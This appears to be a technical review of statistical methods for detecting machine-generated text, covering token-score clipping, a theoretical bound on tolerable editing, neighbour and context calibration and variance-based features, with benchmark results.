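Checking the text can show that a score is unreliable, but it doesn't improve the score. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead change how a detector combines its token scores. The simplest is clipping, which limits how much any one token can contribute.

### How clipping works

For a token score that is higher for machine text, clipping applies a floor before averaging:

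clipped score = max(token score, floor)

When the score is log-likelihood, a floor of −6 caps each token's surprisal at 6 nats, so a token at 10 nats counts as 6. In the earlier example of a text with 97 tokens at 2 nats and three errors at 10, clipping lowers the mean surprisal from 2.24 to 2.12 nats. The errors then raise the mean by 0.12 nats instead of 0.24.

The same cap can protect the Binoculars score if it applies only to the numerator. With a mean cross-entropy of 2.5, the three errors raise the score from 0.80 to 0.85 instead of 0.90. A fourth error no longer pushes the text past the published threshold of 0.901.

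But clipping also lowers the scores of human texts, so that threshold would need resetting. People use rare names and unexpected words, and the cap removes some of this evidence that a person wrote the text. The next table compares the machine text with two invented human texts of 100 tokens each. The first has 92 tokens at 2 nats and 8 at 9 nats, and the second has 98 tokens at 2.5 nats and 2 at 9 nats.

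| Text | Tokens above 6 nats | Mean surprisal | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text with errors | 3 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Human text with many rare words | 8 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Human text with few rare words | 2 | 2.63 | 2.57 |

Clipping narrows the gap between the machine text and the human text with many rare words, from 0.32 to 0.20 nats. It widens the gap between the machine text and the human text with few rare words, from 0.39 to 0.45 nats.

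### How much editing a detector can withstand

Li and colleagues studied this trade-off mathematically. They assume that every writer, human or machine, chooses each token with probabilities that depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. There can be many human writers with different probabilities, but only one machine. An editor interferes with the machine's text. Each token comes from the editor with probability ε and from the machine otherwise. The editor can choose any token and can base the choice on all the earlier text. Statisticians call this Huber contamination.

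Detection becomes impossible when the editor can reproduce some human writer's probabilities exactly. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the machine picks A 80% of the time while a human writer picks it 50% of the time. If the editor replaces each token with probability ε = 0.375 and always picks B, then A occurs with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The edited text now follows the same probabilities as the human text, so no detector can tell them apart, however long the text is.

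In general, the boundary is

ε* = 1 − 1/R

For each human writer, the ratio of the machine's probability to the writer's has a largest value over all contexts and tokens, and R is the smallest of these largest values. In the example, R is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which puts the boundary at 0.375. If ε is at or above the boundary, any detector's worst-case false positive rate and worst-case share of missed machine texts add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. If ε is below it, a test constructed by Li and colleagues has error rates that both approach zero as the text gets longer.

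The boundary is hard to apply to real documents. Because R is a maximum, a single context can determine it. If the machine is 100 times as likely as any human to choose a certain token in one rare context, the boundary is at least 99%, but a short text may never contain that context. The theorem doesn't give the text length needed, and the test requires knowing ε and every human writer's probabilities. The model also assumes that human text is unedited, so it doesn't cover false accusations caused by a person's own refrains or invisible characters.

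The ideal test clips its token scores, so Li and colleagues tried clipping in existing detectors. Setting the floor r above the lowest possible score adds at least εr to the guaranteed average for edited machine text. It adds at most ρr to the average for human text, where ρ is the largest share of human tokens that fall below the floor. Clipping therefore widens the guaranteed gap when ε is larger than ρ. In the table above, errors make up 3% of the machine text, less than the 8% of tokens clipped in one human text but more than the 2% clipped in the other.

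They also prove that, under further conditions, there is a range of ε in which a detector fails completely without clipping but works with it. In a simulation with artificial texts of 4,096 tokens, an editor inserted the tokens with the lowest scores. At a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, four detectors caught none of the edited texts without clipping and at least 99.85% with it.

### Clipping when part of the text is human

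For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used three open models to continue news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories for about 220 tokens. They then replaced part of each continuation with passages from the human original, at random places or at the end, and still counted the text as machine-written. They chose the floors on separate texts and reset each threshold after clipping. The table shows average recall at a target FPR of 5%, before and after clipping. "Entropy gap" is the observed surprisal minus the expected surprisal under the model.

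| Score | Unedited | 20% replaced at random | Last 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 62.6% → 59.7% | 9.2% → 16.8% | 21.0% → 28.7% |
| Mean rank | 70.7% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 21.5% | 0.3% → 34.3% |
| Mean log rank | 67.0% → 63.9% | 12.1% → 21.6% | 24.8% → 33.9% |
| LRR | 71.2% → 67.7% | 22.3% → 48.5% | 30.0% → 51.4% |
| Entropy | 23.4% → 24.3% | 21.3% → 22.7% | 18.4% → 20.4% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 84.6% | 71.3% → 82.8% |
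| Binoculars | 92.0% → 92.5% | 58.8% → 85.7% | 65.3% → 81.0% |

Clipping helped every score on the edited texts, and Binoculars recovered most of what it had lost. The setup suits clipping, though, because nobody repaired the grammar where human and machine passages met, which probably left many very surprising tokens at the joins. All the scores except Binoculars also used the generator itself as the scoring model.

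Five of the seven scores lost recall on unedited text, and the losses were larger at a stricter threshold. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and generator, LRR lost 3.5 points at an FPR of 5% and 9.0 points at 1%. Raw rank lost 5.3 and 11.9 points, respectively. Binoculars barely changed, gaining half a point at 5% and losing one point at 1%.

### Smaller gains on RAID

Li and colleagues also tested clipping on RAID's edits, with a separate limit for each kind of edit. The table again shows recall at a target FPR of 5%, before and after clipping.

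| Score | Misspellings | Wrong capitals | Synonym swaps | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 37.1% → 61.4% | 22.0% → 53.4% | 12.0% → 15.6% | 27.9% → 35.7% |
| Mean log rank | 61.1% → 61.4% | 50.2% → 52.4% | 15.2% → 15.2% | 31.9% → 31.8% |
| LRR | 64.5% → 68.4% | 59.2% → 62.7% | 20.0% → 24.4% | 38.8% → 48.1% |
| Binoculars | 78.4% → 78.7% | 74.1% → 74.5% | 43.6% → 49.9% | 80.8% → 80.8% |

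Clipping improves raw rank greatly, but only to about the level of log rank, so it mostly corrects a fault that taking the logarithm already corrects. It also raised raw rank's recall on unedited RAID texts from 47.9% to as much as 65.4%, because ordinary rare words distort the score even without edits.

The caps that Li and colleagues' procedure selected help explain why Binoculars gained less than one point on most edits. For misspellings, the cap on surprisal was 11.3 nats, so the 10-nat errors in the earlier example would not have changed. The caps were lower in the experiments with inserted human passages, between 4.1 and 5.7 nats. RAID's misspellings change only about one word in 100, and a cap low enough to affect them strongly would also remove evidence from many human tokens.

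For synonym swaps, the procedure chose a low cap of 4.0 nats, which raised Binoculars' recall on the edited texts by 6.3 points. But the same cap lowered recall on unedited machine texts from 80.0% to 70.7% and raised the FPR from 4.6% to 5.6%. For homoglyphs and zero-width spaces, Binoculars did best without clipping, so clipping can't replace Unicode normalization.

Someone using a detector also wouldn't know which edit had been made to a text. With one limit for all 11 edits, Binoculars' average recall rose only from 72.2% to 72.3%. Clipping helped Binoculars more at *NormDetect*'s much stricter threshold. Clipping may also help with unedited text. According to Li and colleagues, the 2026 method kNNProxy clips log-likelihoods to reduce outliers that arise when the scoring model isn't the model that wrote the text.

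### Why a floor does not help with repeated phrases

A floor limits the evidence that one token can give for a human author. Repeated phrases cause the opposite problem. Their tokens have a surprisal near zero, so their log-likelihood is already close to its maximum and a floor leaves it unchanged. Limiting their influence would take a ceiling:

clipped score = min(token score, ceiling)

With a ceiling of −0.5 on log-likelihood, every token counts as at least 0.5 nats of surprisal. In the earlier example of a passage repeated once, the second copy's mean surprisal would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and the mean for the whole text from 1.28 to about 1.5. Perplexity would rise from 3.6 to about 4.5, still far below the 12.2 of the passage without repetition.

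The ceiling does little because repetition affects many tokens by a moderate amount, whereas errors affect a few tokens by a large amount. An error at 10 nats is 8 nats above a mean of 2. A repeated token can't go below zero, so it is at most 2.5 nats below a mean of 2.5. To restore the original mean in this example, the ceiling would have to be set so that every token counts as at least about 2.5 nats, which would remove most of the differences among ordinary predictable tokens. Deleting the second copy restores the mean and keeps those differences.

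A mild upper bound on each token's contribution might still be useful. Guo and colleagues found that predictable tokens distinguish human from machine text less well than improbable ones, so limiting the influence of predictable tokens might lose little evidence. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, suggest upper and lower bounds but test neither.

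Li and colleagues came closest to testing a ceiling with their entropy score. In some of their settings, machine text had higher entropy than human text, so the floor limited the influence of positions where the model was very certain. In those settings, recall averaged over all replacement rates rose by at most 1.5 points, and the texts contained inserted human passages, not repeated phrases. Their cap on surprisal in LRR also limits some evidence for a machine, because surprisal is LRR's numerator, but the cap affects only surprising tokens.

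### Calibrating each token by its neighbours

Clipping treats a surprising token the same way wherever it occurs. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu and colleagues instead adjust each token's score towards those of the tokens beside it. They first convert the scores to probabilities that each token is machine-written. In a simplified version with one weight w, each round of adjustment is

new odds = old odds × exp(2w Σⱼ (2mⱼ − 1))

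The sum covers the two neighbouring tokens, and mⱼ is neighbour j's probability of being machine-written. The full method has four weights learned from labelled texts, and it gives less influence to tokens near the start, where scores are unstable.

Suppose an error has a probability of 0.10 and both its neighbours have 0.80. With w = 1, the exponent is 2 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 2.4. The error's odds rise from 0.11 to 1.22, which raises its probability to 0.55. If each neighbour has another token at 0.80 on its far side, the neighbours' probabilities fall to 0.73 in the same round. The error therefore loses much of its influence, but it also lowers the probabilities of the tokens beside it.

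A repeated phrase would probably gain influence. All its tokens look machine-written, so each one makes its neighbours' scores more machine-like, and a refrain written by a person could score as more machine-like than before.

Wu and colleagues trained the adjustment on essays by the model GPT4All and tested it on essays by six models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it raised recall from 52.4% to 77.9% for log-likelihood and from 0.15% to 37.2% for DetectGPT. A small neural network had many more parameters than the adjustment but did worse on essays by models it hadn't been trained on.

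Neighbours contribute less to these gains than the method's design suggests. When Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that log-likelihood and log rank gained most from the reduced weight on early tokens. The neighbours mattered more for DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on the essays rose from 0.69 to 0.80, but its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.59 on Claude's essays and from 0.89 to 0.63 on ChatGPT-turbo's. The method needs labelled training texts and a detector that produces a score for every token.

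### Using the variation of surprisal

Averaging discards the order and spread of the token scores. Four tokens with surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as four with 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 3.5, but only the second sequence varies. Basani and Chen (2025) argue in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* that human writing varies this way because people mix routine wording with unexpected choices. In their comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the machine essays had lower mean surprisal and lower variance.

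Their detector, DivEye, calculates nine features from the surprisals of a text:

- the mean, the variance, and two measures of the distribution's shape, skewness and kurtosis
- the mean and variance of the change from one token to the next
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the change in that change

DivEye combines its features with a classifier trained on labelled texts. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, its recall on RAID at a false positive rate of 5% was 93.6%, compared with 79.0% for Binoculars. On RAID's edited texts, DivEye caught 80.5% and Binoculars 69.3%. The comparison favours DivEye because it was trained on RAID's own training texts, whereas Binoculars was not trained on labelled texts.

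DivEye did less well on MAGE, a benchmark with many domains and generators. It correctly classified 82.6% of machine texts but falsely flagged 26.3% of human ones. Its AUROC of 0.88 was still well above Binoculars' 0.71.

DivEye's features don't limit the influence of single tokens, although it held up fairly well on edited texts. Basani and Chen count grammatical deviations among the traits of human writing. Variance is more sensitive to such errors than the mean. Suppose a 100-token machine text has a mean surprisal of 2 nats and a variance of 4. Changing three typical tokens into 10-nat errors raises the mean by 12% and the variance by about 44%. Skewness and kurtosis use third and fourth powers, so they depend even more on extreme tokens.

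Variance is less sensitive than the mean to a single repeat. If the passage in the earlier example has a variance of 4, adding a second copy at a constant 0.05 nats halves the mean but lowers the variance only to about 3.5. With ten copies, the variance falls to about 0.9, so a human text could look very uniform.

The May 2026 follow-up by Wu and colleagues, *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling*, combines variation in token scores with calibration by neighbours. The method measures how much the scores after the unstable opening vary between neighbouring tokens and between tokens separated by half the remaining text. For each measurement, it looks up what share of the training texts in the same range were machine-written. It averages these shares and adds the result, with a learned weight, to the calibrated score. In the paper's examples, machine text varied less than human text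 on all the measurements. Low variation could also count against human templates and refrains, which vary little for other reasons.

### Averages over unlike contexts

Kempton and colleagues argue that averaging itself hides much of the evidence, because a surprisal of 3 nats is high where one continuation is obvious but ordinary where many are possible. They grouped tokens by context, using the scoring model's internal activations just before each token. The table shows the mean surprisal of human text and GPT-5.4 text in five of the ten largest of their 50 groups.

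| Group | Share of tokens from human text | Human | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 1.78 | 1.18 |
| 31 | 45% | 4.11 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 36% | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| 13 | 44% | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| 15 | 14% | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Across all groups, mean surprisal is 3.22 for human text and 3.05 for GPT-5.4, a small difference. GPT-5.4's tokens are clearly more predictable than human ones in groups 4 and 31, but less predictable in groups 5, 13 and 15. Most tokens in group 15 come from GPT-5.4, and their high surprisal raises GPT-5.4's overall mean.

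Kempton and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups hides or reverses a pattern within them. In their example, one hospital has better survival rates than another for both mild and severe cases, but a worse overall rate because a larger share of its cases are severe. The pattern doesn't hold in every group of tokens, so this isn't a strict case of the paradox, and Kempton and colleagues say they use the term broadly.

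Their remedy is to learn what scores are normal in each context. Two small neural networks predict the mean and spread of a token's score g from a description z of its context, one for human text and the other for machine text. The calibrated score of a text is

Σᵢ ln [p(gᵢ | zᵢ, human) / p(gᵢ | zᵢ, machine)]

DMAP is a score based on the total probability of the candidates ranked above the observed token. A lower total suggests that a machine wrote the text. The next table gives results for GPT-5.4 before and after calibration, using the first 200 tokens of each text and the small scoring model OPT-125M.

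| Score | AUROC | Recall at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 0.56 → 0.92 | 5.7% → 33.0% |
| Mean log rank | 0.54 → 0.86 | 4.9% → 25.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, per-token version | 0.63 → 0.85 | 7.9% → 19.3% |
| DMAP | 0.69 → 0.94 | 6.8% → 55.0% |

Calibration raised AUROC in all 30 comparisons on text from GPT-5.4 and five other models. Part of the gain comes from training on labelled texts from the target generator, which most of the uncalibrated scores lacked. DMAP is a fairer comparison because its uncalibrated version also learns from labelled texts, but with one profile for all contexts. Calibration still improved DMAP by a large margin, which supports the argument that context matters.

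Other results suggest that there are problems besides averaging over unlike contexts. DALD, an earlier method, retrains the scoring model on the generator's output and then uses the ordinary Fast-DetectGPT score, which still combines all contexts. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 on GPT-5.4. When the detectors had to recognize text from any of three recent models, DALD caught 45.7% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%, compared with 22.5% for calibrated DMAP.

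Calibration also transfers poorly to new kinds of writing. On domains left out of training, AUROC typically fell by 8 to 12 points. At an FPR of 1%, calibrated DMAP's recall on GPT-5.4 text fell from 46.8% on familiar domains to 16.7% on new ones. On older GPT-3.5 text, where the uncalibrated scores already worked well, calibration lowered the AUROC of the per-token Fast-DetectGPT score from 0.97 to 0.95.

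Calibration by context does not necessarily limit the influence of an error either. Kempton and colleagues assume that scores in a given context follow a normal distribution, although they found that real surprisals are skewed. Suppose the networks predict a mean surprisal of 3 nats with a standard deviation of 2.5 for human text, and a mean of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2 for machine text. A token at 2.5 nats then contributes −0.24 to the total, while an error at 10 nats contributes 2.89, enough to cancel about 12 such tokens. For this reason, they recommend studying caps on each token's contribution, but they tested only text without deliberate edits.
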